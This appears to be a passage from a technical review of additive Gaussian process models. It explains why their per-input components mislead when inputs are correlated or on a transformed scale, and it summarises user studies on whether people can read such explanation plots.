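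Doumont and colleagues give reasons to distrust older comparisons. They found recent papers whose own versions of the rescaled GP performed noticeably worse than the original, and others that left it out. A different method won by a clear margin on each of three common synthetic functions, so an author could support almost any method by choosing the right test. The additive models that succeeded in 2015 were compared with an ordinary GP that lacked the rescaled prior. Someone would have to repeat those comparisons against the rescaled GP to find out how much of the advantage remains.

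Some engineers want a readable surrogate even if it does not search better, because they have to justify each decision. *inRAN* (Zhao, Zhang and Liu, 2026) describes such a system for mobile networks, which decides how much radio capacity to give one group of users so that their delay stays below 500 milliseconds at least 70% of the time. Its surrogate is a set of ten Kolmogorov–Arnold networks rather than a GP. These networks add up one-input curves, and deeper ones pass the sums through further curves. The system can convert each network into a formula, and it measures uncertainty by how much the ten networks' predictions differ.

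The system met its target in 92.67% of 300 rounds. A competing system based on an ordinary GP met it in 55.67%, but its designers did not build it for this kind of target, and the two systems also search and adapt to network changes differently. The gap is therefore weak evidence about how the surrogates themselves compare.

The only formula that Zhao and colleagues print is linear in the allocated capacity and quadratic in the signal setting, with no interaction between them. A first-order GP could represent the same function as two curves that can be plotted separately, with error bars from the same model. The test had only those two inputs, so even an unrestricted GP is easy to inspect, since one contour plot shows its entire prediction.

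## What a component means when inputs are correlated

An orthogonal component depends on the input distribution as well as on the function, so engineers can be misled when they read the curve for one input as the effect of that input, as they usually do.

The function $x_1x_2$ shows how much this can matter. Suppose that the inputs are independent, each with variance 1 and mean $m$. The functional ANOVA is

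$$x_1x_2 = m^2 + m(x_1-m) + m(x_2-m) + (x_1-m)(x_2-m).$$

The two main effects have variance $m^2$ each and the interaction has variance 1, so the interaction's share is $1/(1+2m^2)$. This share is 100% if both means are 0, one third if both are 1, and 5% if both are 3. The curve for $x_1$ is flat when both means are 0 and has slope 3 when both are 3. If a factory moved to a higher operating range, an important interaction's share of the variance in its model could therefore fall to almost zero, although the process had not changed. Sobol indices from two studies are comparable only if the studies used similar input distributions.

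Stating the distribution next to the plot deals with this problem when the inputs are independent. It is not enough when they are correlated, because the usual definition of a component no longer works and the data may not be sufficient to separate the inputs' effects.

### Where the orthogonality proof needs independence

Lu and colleagues prove that OAK's components are those of the functional ANOVA. In the proof, they average over the inputs one at a time, which requires the inputs to be independent, so this step fails when the inputs are correlated. For two standard normal inputs with correlation 0.8, the component $x_1x_2$ still averages to zero over each input's own distribution, as OAK requires, but its average over the joint distribution is 0.8.

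OAK's variance shares are also wrong when inputs are correlated. Its formula for the Sobol indices multiplies one-input integrals. For a model that had learned $f = x_1+x_2+x_1x_2$ exactly, with standard normal inputs, the formula would therefore give each component a share of one third whatever the correlation.

| Correlation of the inputs | Both main effects together | Interaction |
|---|---|---|
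| 0.8 | 69% | 31% |
| 0 | 67% | 33% |
| −0.8 | 20% | 80% |

With a correlation of −0.8, the two main effects mostly cancel, and the interaction accounts for most of the variation a user would see.

### Two inputs that carry the same information

Suppose that two sensors always give the same reading, so $x_1=x_2$, and that the output rises by 2 for each unit of the reading. A model with one straight line per input has the form $\beta_1x_1+\beta_2x_2$, and suppose the slopes have independent normal priors with mean 0 and variance 1. Even plenty of data will determine only the sum, $\beta_1+\beta_2=2$. Each slope then has posterior mean 1 and standard deviation 0.71, and the correlation between the slopes is −1. The true function might be $2x_1$, with the second sensor irrelevant, or $2x_2$, with the first irrelevant. Centring the curves does not determine the split, because lines of any slope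 can be centred to average zero.

Inputs are rarely identical, and even a small difference between them lets the data separate their effects eventually. With noise variance 1 and $n$ observations of two inputs that have variance 1 and correlation $\rho$, each slope has posterior variance

$$\frac12\left[\frac{1}{1+n(1+\rho)}+\frac{1}{1+n(1-\rho)}\right].$$

| Correlation of the inputs | Standard deviation of each slope, 100 observations | Standard deviation of each slope, 10,000 observations |
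|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | 0.01 |
| 0.9 | 0.22 | 0.02 |
| 0.99 | 0.50 | 0.07 |
| 1 | 0.71 | 0.71 |

More data can make up for a correlation of 0.9 between inputs. At 0.99, 10,000 observations give a slightly more precise slope than 100 observations of independent inputs.

Curved effects can be ambiguous even when the inputs have no linear correlation. Statisticians call this concurvity. *Curve Your Enthusiasm* (Siems, Ripken and colleagues, 2023) defines perfect concurvity as a set of one-input curves, not all zero, that add up to a constant on the data. Adding these curves to a fitted model changes its predictions on the data only by a constant. *Additive Models with Trend Filtering* (2017) cites a 1989 result by Buja, Hastie and Tibshirani that the curves of a standard additive model are unique if there is no concurvity. *Challenges in interpretability of additive models* (2025) adds that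 orthogonality constraints do not remove the ambiguity when inputs depend on each other.

Siems and colleagues illustrate the problem with $x_1=z$ and $x_2=|z|$, where $z$ is standard normal. A model can represent the output $|z|$ as a V-shaped curve in $x_1$, a straight line in $x_2$, or any mixture of the two. Because the two inputs are uncorrelated, checking their correlation would not reveal the problem.

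The wind-farm model of Brealy and colleagues has perfect concurvity for a similar reason, because the squares of its sine and cosine inputs always add up to 1. Adding the same parabola to the curves for both inputs changes every prediction by the same constant. The combined effect of direction stays the same, but the shape of each individual curve is partly arbitrary.

### What the error bands show and what they hide

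A GP has an advantage over models that return a single set of curves, because its error bands widen when the data cannot separate two inputs. In the two-sensor example, the band of two standard deviations around each slope runs from −0.4 to 2.4, so a user can see that neither slope is well determined.

But separate plots don't show that the two slopes must add up to 2. Both bands include zero, so a user might conclude that neither sensor matters and drop both, although together they determine the output. The model's predictions do reflect the constraint. At $x_1=x_2=1$ it predicts 2 with no uncertainty, and at $x_1=1$, $x_2=-1$, a combination that never occurs in the data, it predicts 0 with a standard deviation of 1.4.

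The plots don't show the covariance between the components. Software could report it as a correlation next to the plots, but it is simpler to plot the sum of the two curves along the input combinations that occur in the data, which here gives a line with slope 2 and no visible band.

The bands also depend on the prior variances, which users normally fit to the data. If the slopes have prior variances $v_1$ and $v_2$, the posterior mean of $\beta_1$ is $2v_1/(v_1+v_2)$ and its variance is $v_1v_2/(v_1+v_2)$. With identical inputs, the marginal likelihood depends only on the sum $v_1+v_2$, so prior variances of 1 and 1 fit exactly as well as 2 and 0. If the optimiser stops at 2 and 0, the model attributes the whole effect to the first sensor, with an error band of zero width. Refitting from several starting points, or averaging over the prior variances, would show that the attribution is arbitrary.

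### Defining components for dependent inputs

Giles Hooker proposed a functional ANOVA for dependent inputs in 2007, building on earlier work by Charles Stone and Jianhua Huang. Ferrere, Bousquet and colleagues (2026), in *Generalized Functional ANOVA*, restate its central condition. Under the joint distribution of the inputs, each component must be orthogonal to every function of a smaller subset of its own inputs:

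$$\mathbb{E}\big[f_S(\mathbf{x}_S)\,g_T(\mathbf{x}_T)\big]=0 \quad\text{for every } T\subsetneq S \text{ and every function } g_T.$$

An interaction between $x_1$ and $x_2$ therefore cannot contain any part that could be written as a function of $x_1$ alone or $x_2$ alone. The main effects of different inputs may still be correlated.

For $x_1x_2$ with standard normal inputs and correlation $\rho$, solving these conditions gives each input the main effect

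$$\frac{\rho}{1+\rho^2}\,(x^2-1).$$

When the inputs are strongly correlated, $x_1x_2$ is close to both $x_1^2$ and $x_2^2$, so the decomposition assigns most of it to the main effects of $x_1$ and $x_2$, in equal parts. At a correlation of 0.8, the interaction accounts for only 5% of the variance, compared with 100% when the inputs are independent with mean 0.

Other definitions give different curves. *The Quadrilateral Loss* (2026), a paper on additivity in neural networks, mentions accumulated local effects as an alternative. This method averages the model's slope along $x_1$ over the cases that occur near each value of $x_1$, then adds up these averages to make a curve. The table compares four definitions for $x_1x_2$ at a correlation of 0.8.

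| Definition of the curve for $x_1$ | Curve | Height at $x_1=2$ |
|---|---|---|
| Average over $x_2$, ignoring the correlation (OAK, partial dependence) | 0 | 0 |
| Accumulated local effects | $0.4(x_1^2-1)$ | 1.2 |
| Hooker's functional ANOVA | $0.49(x_1^2-1)$ | 1.5 |
| Average output among cases with that $x_1$, minus the overall average | $0.8(x_1^2-1)$ | 2.4 |

All four describe the same function correctly. The flat curve shows the average output if someone set $x_1$ and left $x_2$ to vary independently. The steepest curve shows the output to expect after observing $x_1$, when $x_2$ is probably high if $x_1$ is high and low if $x_1$ is low. Hooker's curves add up to the best approximation that a sum of one-input curves can give over the cases that occur. Readers can't tell which of these a plot shows if its caption is only "effect of $x_1$".

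Hooker's version is harder to compute, but Ferrere and colleagues provide an explicit set of building blocks for it. For a pair of inputs, each block is a product of two Legendre polynomials, one per input, divided by the joint density of the pair. When one averages a block times any function of $x_1$, the density cancels and the result has the integral of a Legendre polynomial in $x_2$ as a factor, so the average is zero. The division requires a density that stays above some positive number over the whole input range. This rules out identical inputs, and also the sine and cosine of a wind direction, which always lie on a circle. In a region with few observations, the density is small and hard to estimate, so the blocks there become large and unreliable.

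Ferrere and colleagues tested the method on neural networks, boosted trees and additive models fitted to six real data sets. Main effects and pair interactions accounted for at least 85% of the variance of each model's predictions. The method only needs evaluations of the fitted model, so it would also work on a GP's posterior mean, but would not give error bands. Ferrere and colleagues acknowledge that its statistical accuracy is still an open question.

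Hooker's condition is difficult to build into a GP's kernel. It requires the interaction to average to zero over the distribution of $x_2$ given $x_1$, which changes with $x_1$, whereas OAK's one-input kernels each average to zero over a fixed distribution. No single kernel for $x_2$ can satisfy the condition at every value of $x_1$, so building it in would mean giving up the product form and the fast recursion for summing interactions that depends on it.

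This may be why recent additive GPs still rely on independence. *Hypothesis Testing for Nonlinear and Interactive Effects Using Additive Gaussian Processes* (Wiecha, Harrington and colleagues, 2026) separates main effects from pair interactions by a standard scheme that implicitly assumes uncorrelated inputs. Tan and colleagues use the same one-input constrained kernels as Durrande and colleagues. *A new kernel-based approach for the global sensitivity analysis of models* (2026) allows correlated inputs, but it measures importance and does not produce curves. No additive GP from 2025 or 2026 appears to build the dependence between inputs into its components.

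### Dividing the variance among correlated inputs

Chastaing and Le Gratiet (2013), in *ANOVA decomposition of conditional Gaussian processes for sensitivity analysis with dependent inputs*, take an easier route. They keep the constrained kernels and change the importance measure instead. Their index for a component adds its covariance with the rest of the function:

$$S_u=\frac{\mathbb{V}[f_u]+\mathrm{Cov}[f_u,\,f-f_u]}{\mathbb{V}[f]}.$$

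The indices always sum to 1, but they are no longer ordinary shares because an index can be negative or greater than 1. For $f=2x_1-x_2$, with inputs of variance 1 and correlation 0.8, the index is 1.33 for $x_1$ and −0.33 for $x_2$. The negative index means that $x_2$ cancels part of the variation due to $x_1$, not that $x_2$ is unimportant.

Chastaing and Le Gratiet compute the index for many random draws from the GP's posterior, which gives it an error bar. In a test with independent inputs, their 95% intervals contained the true main-effect index 91% to 97% of the time, compared with 39% to 67% for intervals that used the posterior mean and accounted only for sampling error. For interactions, the intervals from posterior draws contained the true index only 74% to 81% of the time.

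Another test used a standard three-input function with $x_1=x_2$. The method attributed 31% of the variance to $x_1$ and 44% to $x_2$. A model that treated the two as a single input attributed 75% to it, so the total was right. The split presumably comes from training runs in which the two inputs differed. A simulator can produce such runs, but a real process in which the inputs are always equal cannot.

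A model of river flooding shows how much the split between correlated inputs can depend on the method. Among its eight inputs, the flow rate and a friction coefficient have a correlation of 0.5. Chastaing and Le Gratiet compared their GP with a regression method based on Hooker's kind of decomposition. The two methods agreed on the other six inputs and on the total for flow and friction, but the regression method attributed most of that total to the flow rate, while the GP divided it more evenly. For strongly correlated inputs, the total for the group is therefore safer to report than the individual indices.

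The user also needs to know the full joint distribution of the inputs. Chastaing and Le Gratiet gave the three inputs of the test function two joint distributions with the same rank correlation, 0.7, but one tied low values together more tightly than high ones. The two sets of estimates did not overlap for the main effect of $x_1$ or for its interaction with $x_3$.

### Penalising correlated curves

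Siems and colleagues try to prevent the ambiguity during fitting, without changing the definition of a component. They add a penalty equal to the average absolute correlation between pairs of fitted curves, evaluated on the data. They tested it mainly on neural additive models, which are GAMs that use a small neural network for each curve.

When the output was $x_1$ and a second input was identical to it, the unpenalised model used both inputs. The penalised model used only one, but which one varied with the random starting point. When the correlation was 0.9 instead of 1, the penalised model tended to select $x_1$.

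On the California house-price data, the penalty raised the test error by about 10%, from 0.58 to 0.64, but it made the importance of each input vary less across 60 random starts. The curves for the number of households and for population were small with the penalty, whereas without it they were large and mostly cancelled each other. For some strongly correlated pairs, such as longitude and latitude, the importance scores formed two clusters because the model relied on different inputs in different runs.

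The penalty makes the plots tidier but can make them less accurate. If the true function is $x_1+x_2$ and the inputs have a correlation of 0.9, the correct curves also have a correlation of 0.9, and the penalty pushes the model away from them. The penalty is most useful when the user believes that one of the inputs is redundant. In a GP, it would also remove the closed-form posterior, because a penalty on correlations does not correspond to a Gaussian prior. The sensor example suggests that, for a GP, it is usually better to keep the wide bands and also plot the sum.

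### Curves that add on a transformed scale

Even with independent inputs, the curves may not add up on the scale the user cares about. The wind-farm curves add up on a transformed power scale, and curves for a yes-or-no outcome usually add up to the log-odds or a similar score. Adding 1 to the log-odds raises a probability of 50% to 73%, but it raises a probability of 1% to only 2.7%.

A model without interactions on the log-odds scale has interactions on the probability scale. Suppose a patient's log-odds start at −3 and each of two risk factors adds 2. The probability is 5% with neither factor, 27% with one and 73% with both. Whichever factor is added first raises the probability by 22 percentage points, and the other raises it by 46, although both add the same amount to the log-odds. A doctor asking whether two risks reinforce each other therefore has to specify the scale.

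Changing the scale of the output can also remove an interaction. For positive inputs, $\log(x_1x_2)=\log x_1+\log x_2$, so a first-order GP fitted to the logarithm of the output can represent the product exactly with two curves. Each curve then shows the effect of its input as a percentage change in the output.

A GP classifier averages the probability over its uncertainty about the score, so the sum of the mean curves alone does not determine the prediction. Two patients whose mean curves have the same heights can get different predicted probabilities. If the transformation is the normal distribution function, a mean score of 1 gives a probability of 84% when the score is certain and 67% when its standard deviation is 2.

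### Why a component is not a causal effect

A component describes how the fitted model uses an input. Using it to predict what would happen if someone changed that input requires further assumptions about how the data arose.

Wiecha and colleagues applied their additive GP to 1,693 census tracts in North Carolina and found that arsenic levels in private wells were associated with the prevalence of obesity and that the strength of this association may vary with income. They rightly call it an association, because tracts with more arsenic may differ in other ways that affect obesity. The model could fit a smooth curve with a narrow uncertainty band whether or not arsenic itself affects obesity.

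A fitted component can reflect an unmeasured cause rather than the effect of its input. Suppose the output is $2z$ and the recorded input is $x=z+e$, where $z$ and $e$ are independent with variance 1 and nobody has measured $z$. The fitted line for $x$ has slope 1, although changing $x$ would not affect the output.

Adding more inputs can cause the opposite error. Suppose $x_1$ affects the output only through $x_2$, with $x_2=x_1+e$ and output $2x_2$. A model with both inputs correctly learns a flat curve for $x_1$ and a slope of 2 for $x_2$, but raising $x_1$ by one unit would still raise the output by 2.

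Simulations avoid the first error because the engineer sets every input, so no hidden cause can influence both an input and the output. The curve shows a causal effect within the simulator if the surrogate is accurate. The second error can still occur when the engineer applies the result to the real system. In the flood model, the water depth is proportional to $(Q/K_s)^{0.6}$, where $Q$ is the flow rate and $K_s$ the friction coefficient. Doubling the flow with the coefficient fixed raises the depth by 52%. But Chastaing and Le Gratiet assume that the two inputs are correlated, because the coefficient increases with the flow in real rivers. If it rose by 20% when the flow doubled, the depth would increase by only 36%.

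## Whether people understand and use the explanations

A curve for one input can be exact and still mislead someone who doesn't know which input distribution or scale it refers to. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2019), a survey of the field, calls a model decomposable if a person can make sense of each part separately, and simulatable if a person can work through the whole model in their head. A GAM can be both, but interactions or a link function make it less so. A particular doctor or engineer may still not understand a model that is transparent in both ways, so understanding has to be tested with people.

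No published study appears to have shown people the components of an additive GP and tested what they understood. Duvenaud and colleagues call low-order functions "useful and easy to plot", but ease of plotting does not show that people can read the plots. Brealy, Cheng, Lu and their colleagues interpreted curves from models they had built themselves. The closest evidence comes from studies of GAM plots and of explanations for Bayesian optimisation, which usually relies on a GP.

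### Tuning an egg cooker with and without explanations

*Explanation Format Does Not Matter; But Explanations Do* (Chakraborty, Koelle and colleagues, 2025) reports a study, called Eggsbert, in which 213 people tuned a simulated egg-cooking machine. The cooking time depended on six inputs, including the egg's mass, its starting temperature and the altitude. For each egg, the screen showed an optimiser's recommended settings, some of which were deliberately wrong. Participants could adjust four or five of the inputs and had five attempts. After each attempt, they learned whether the egg was undercooked, perfect or overcooked.

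Each participant first cooked three eggs with only the recommended settings, then three more with an explanation that named the inputs to leave alone and gave a range for each of the others. One third of the participants saw the explanation as a bar chart, one third as rules and one third as text. The explanations came from TNTRules, which samples the search space, clusters the samples by their settings and the GP's predictions, and reports the limits of each cluster.

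| Average result | Without explanation | With explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect eggs | 29% | 54% |
| "I was able to understand the recommendations" (1–5) | 3.4 | 3.9 |
| "I was able to understand the machine" (1–5) | 3.1 | 3.7 |
| Mental demand (0–100) | 65 | 59 |

Participants also trusted the system slightly more with an explanation. The three formats did not differ significantly on any of these measures. But with 71 people per format, the study had only about an 80% chance of detecting a 15-percentage-point difference in success between two formats, so it could easily have missed a smaller one.

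The benefit of explanations is harder to measure than it appears from the table, because participants always cooked the eggs without explanations first. Chakraborty and colleagues varied the eggs to limit learning, but participants still had more practice with the controls by the second half. A group that cooked all six eggs without explanations would have shown how much practice contributed.

The explanations also came close to giving the answer. For the ostrich egg, the temperature slider ran from 0 to 35 degrees, the explanation recommended 32 to 34, and the correct value was 34. A participant could follow this advice without knowing how temperature affects cooking time. A component curve would show that relationship, but the user would have to work out the best setting from it. The study measured understanding only by asking participants whether they understood, and Chakraborty and colleagues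 acknowledge that success may have made participants feel they understood.

The study found no evidence that people relied too heavily on the explanations, since 44% of participants who succeeded had tried values outside the suggested ranges. But all the explanations were accurate, so the study could not show whether people would notice a wrong one.

### Explaining why an optimiser proposed a trial

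An optimiser may propose a setting because it expects a good result or because it knows little about that region. ShapleyBO, a method that Rodemann, Croppi and colleagues (2024) present in *Explaining Bayesian Optimization by Shapley Values Facilitates Human-AI Collaboration*, separates these two reasons for each parameter. It applies Shapley values to the score that the optimiser uses to choose a trial instead of to the predicted output. When the aim is to minimise the output, the optimiser chooses the point with the lowest value of

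$$\mathrm{cb}(\mathbf{x}) = \mu(\mathbf{x}) - \lambda\,\sigma(\mathbf{x}),$$

where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the GP's posterior mean and standard deviation, and $\lambda$ sets how strongly the search favours uncertain points. Shapley values are linear, so the contribution of parameter $j$ splits into two parts:

$$\phi_j(\mathrm{cb}) = \phi_j(\mu) - \lambda\,\phi_j(\sigma).$$

Suppose $\lambda = 2$. The proposed temperature contributes $-3$ to the mean and 0.5 to the standard deviation, so it contributes $-4$ to the score. The proposed pressure contributes $+1$ to the mean and 2 to the standard deviation, so it contributes $-3$. The optimiser therefore chose the temperature mainly because its predicted result is better. It chose the pressure because testing it would provide more information, even though its predicted result is slightly worse. An engineer who already knows that this pressure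 works badly has a reason to reject the proposal.

With a first-order GP and independent inputs, the mean part is the height of the parameter's centred curve. The uncertainty part still needs a Shapley calculation, because standard deviations do not add.

The collaboration experiment used simulated people, based on real data from 15 volunteers who had lifted a two-kilogram load while wearing a robotic back support. The volunteers had compared pairs of settings for how much the device helped with lifting and lowering. Rodemann and colleagues used these choices to build a preference function for each volunteer. A second Bayesian optimiser then simulated the user, starting with 90 data points while the main optimiser had three.

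For each proposal, the simulated user calculated the ratio between the two parameters' mean contributions. If this ratio differed by more than a factor of two from the average in the simulated user's own search, the simulated user replaced the proposal with one of its own. The researchers ran 40 simulations of ten trials for each volunteer's preference function. The team with access to Shapley values found better settings than the optimiser alone, the simulated user alone, and two teams with other rules for stepping in. One of those teams compared the settings directly, so the Shapley values provided useful information beyond the settings themselves. The team with Shapley values did better for all 15 preference functions, and the difference was statistically significant for ten.

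These results suggest that Shapley values contain useful information about when to overrule an optimiser, but they don't show that a person could read the values and act on them in time. Rodemann and colleagues propose a user study as a next step. The advantage also depended on how much the simulated user knew at the start. When the simulated user had far less initial knowledge, all the teams did worse than the optimiser alone.

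Tests with people are rare in this field. Of the earlier methods that Chakraborty and colleagues reviewed, only CoExBO, which helps users choose between proposed battery designs, had been tested with people. *Building Trust in Black-box Optimization* (Nezami and Anahideh, 2026) has since proposed a wide range of measures to explain a search, such as the distance between a new trial and earlier ones. The measures were evaluated on benchmark problems, which can't show whether they increase an engineer's trust or improve a decision.

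### What data scientists missed in GAM plots

Additive GPs and GAMs produce the same kind of curve, so the mistakes people make in reading GAM plots are likely to recur with additive GPs. In *Interpreting Interpretability* (2020), Kaur, Nori and colleagues gave 11 data scientists a model that predicted whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. Six used a GAM with its plots, and five used SHAP plots of a boosted-tree model with similar accuracy. The researchers had planted errors in the data and asked the participants about the relationship between each affected input and income.

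| Planted problem | Participants who found it |
|---|---|
| Age set to 38 for a tenth of the high earners | 4 of 11 |
| Education recorded as two separate inputs | 3 of 11 |
| Working hours divided into arbitrary bins | 3 of 11 |
| The same type of employer listed under three names | 1 of 11 |

The questions directed participants to the right plots, yet most participants missed each of these problems. The age error produced a spike at 38 that no one would expect from ordinary knowledge of careers and pay. An additive GP might have hidden this spike. The GAM used boosted trees, which can jump at a single age, whereas a squared-exponential curve with a lengthscale of ten years would smooth most of the spike away. A shorter lengthscale might have a higher marginal likelihood and let the curve follow the spike, but it would also make the whole curve more wiggly.

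Kaur and colleagues then surveyed 197 data scientists. Few participants could accurately describe what the plots showed, even after a standard tutorial. Some trusted the tools because they were publicly available and produced visualisations. Participants also tended to favour deploying the model even after noticing something suspicious or seeing manipulated explanations that made no sense. More experienced data scientists did this less often.

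*NODE-GAM* (2021), which introduces a neural-network version of a GAM, reports that people in the study by Kaur and colleagues still answered more accurately with the GAM than with SHAP, felt more confident and found the task less demanding. It also cites a clinical study in which doctors could interpret a GAM, and another study in which users discovered more patterns with a GAM than with a decision tree. The comparison with SHAP favours readable models over post-hoc explanations, but the two groups saw different models as well as different plots. Greater confidence is also not clearly a benefit if many users misunderstand what they see.

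### How many curves and surfaces a person can use

No study has established a maximum number of plots, but several have measured what makes them harder to read. Kruschel, Bohlen and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying Visual Properties of GAM Shape Plots*, asked 57 people to rate the mental effort of reading 144 GAM curves on a scale from 1 to 9. The number of turning points, meaning peaks and troughs, predicted the average ratings best:

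$$\text{effort} = 1.72 + 1.38\,\ln(1 + \text{turning points}).$$

The formula gives 1.7 for a curve that only rises or only falls, 4.4 for one with six turning points and 7.1 for one with 50. It explained 86% of the variation in the average ratings.

For a GP, the lengthscale largely determines the number of turning points in a curve. A random curve from a squared-exponential prior has, on average, $\sqrt3\,r/(\pi\ell) \approx 0.55\,r/\ell$ turning points over an input range of width $r$, where $\ell$ is the lengthscale. A lengthscale of half the range gives about one turning point, and one of a tenth of the range gives five or six. The posterior mean tends to be smoother than a random draw, so most GP curves should be easy to read individually.

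Kruschel and colleagues recruited 83 people and excluded the 26 who made any mistake on five questions about line graphs, so the remaining participants were better than average at reading graphs. They also showed each curve without labels or context, so the ratings do not measure the effort of combining several curves or relating them to a real problem.

*COGAM* (Abdul, von der Weth and colleagues, 2020) measures the effort of reading a whole page of plots by dividing each curve into "visual chunks" at its turning points. A curve with two turning points has three chunks, so ten such curves have 30. The method reduces the total by smoothing some curves, straightening others and removing the least useful. It shows all the straight-line effects in one chart of slopes. Replacing six of the ten curves with slopes would leave 12 chunks and six marks on the chart. Additive GPs that separate linear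 from nonlinear effects, such as those of Wu and colleagues, already provide what this display needs.

Abdul and colleagues tested their displays with 398 people and compared them with ordinary GAMs and sparse linear models. According to *Human-centred explainable AI*, an NUS Computing article about the project, the tests covered how easily people read an explanation, how well they remembered it and how well they applied it to new cases. Abdul and colleagues conclude that some simplified GAMs reduce mental effort without losing accuracy.

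Experiments with other types of explanation also support keeping explanations short. *How do Humans Understand Explanations from Machine Learning Systems?* (2018) recruited 100 people for each of six experiments on the complexity of explanations. According to *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025), longer explanations and repeated variables slowed people down and made them less satisfied. Kaur and colleagues cite another experiment, by Forough Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues, in which people could predict a model's output more easily when the model had few inputs. Showing people too much of a model's workings could make them more likely to follow its mistakes, apparently because of information overload.

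Interaction surfaces are harder to read than curves. *Interpretability-by-Design with Accurate Locally Additive Models and Conditional Feature Effects* (2026) introduces CALM, a model that uses several curves for one input instead of surfaces. In a model of bicycle rentals, for example, the hour of the day has one curve for working days and another for days off. In a user study, 25 people answered questions about the effect of the hour, first using CALM's curves and then using a main-effect curve with heatmaps for the interactions.

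| Correct answers | CALM's curves | Main effect and heatmaps |
|---|---|---|
| All participants | 54% | 34% |
| The 13 advanced or expert participants | 65% | 31% |
| How long until the prediction falls by 50 rentals? | 40% | 12% |
| The other question | 68% | 56% |

Expertise in machine learning did not help people read the heatmaps. But the size of the gap is uncertain, because the scores come from only two questions per display and participants had practised on CALM's curves with five warm-up questions. A large gap on the question about 50 rentals is still plausible, because answering it from the heatmaps requires reading the main effect and the interactions at several hours and adding them up.

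Users of OAK face the same task, so these results support plotting the sum of the main effect and the interaction, as with age and activity for the bank customers. If the second input is continuous, software could draw one line for each of a few chosen values. This changes only the display, so it does not reduce the model's accuracy, and the joint posterior gives the correct error band for each line.

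The number of curves has to stay small for people to read them. The CALM paper describes two curves for the hour in the rental data as readable at a glance and eight as not, although this wasn't tested with users. Allowing up to two, four or eight curves per input closed 43%, 62% and 71% of the accuracy gap between a GAM and boosted trees, so the last doubling added the least. OAK's three components for pumadyn are easy to manage, but the 36 curves and surfaces in the all-orders model of concrete are probably too many to use without ranking them.

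### Reading the error bands

A GP's curves come with uncertainty bands, which could discourage the over-trust that Kaur and colleagues observed. Only three people in their study noticed that education appeared twice among the inputs. An additive GP would often give both inputs wide bands, as in the two-sensor example, and a user could then notice the duplication.

But users may misread the bands. *FINCH* (2025) presents a tool that shows how groups of inputs affect a single prediction, and tests it with people very experienced in machine learning. They were confused at first about what "uncertainty" meant in the plots, and one took it to mean the uncertainty of the model's prediction. Participants found the display of interaction effects the hardest to understand.

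The same confusion would be more serious with an additive GP, because the bands of its components don't add up to the band of the prediction. A user test should therefore include judging the uncertainty of a prediction, not just saying whether the bands look helpful.

### Checking curves against what experts know

Defenders of GAMs argue that a doctor can recognise a curve that contradicts medical knowledge without understanding how the model was fitted. They are replying to the objection by Mohammadi, Muandet and colleagues that even these models may be opaque to doctors. The survey *Interpretability and Explainability* (2020) cites a pneumonia study in which GAMs with pair interactions performed about as well as opaque models and were easier to check and correct. In that study, Rich Caruana and colleagues found that the model assigned a lower risk of death to patients with asthma. Doctors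 could attribute this to the more intensive treatment that hospitals gave these patients. A model that recommended less care for them would have been dangerous, but the researchers could see the effect and remove it.

The pneumonia study shows that experts can catch a serious error this way, but not how reliably. The data scientists who overlooked the spike at age 38 could have recognized it as strange without specialist knowledge. Explanations can even reduce scrutiny. *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* describes an experiment with more than 1,500 people in which those who saw an explanation for each recommendation were more likely to accept the recommendations, even wrong ones.

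An expert is also unlikely to question a plausible curve, even when the model's assumptions produced its shape. For example, an engineer would probably accept that wind speed has a similar effect in every direction, but in the wind-farm model the first-order kernel imposed this pattern.
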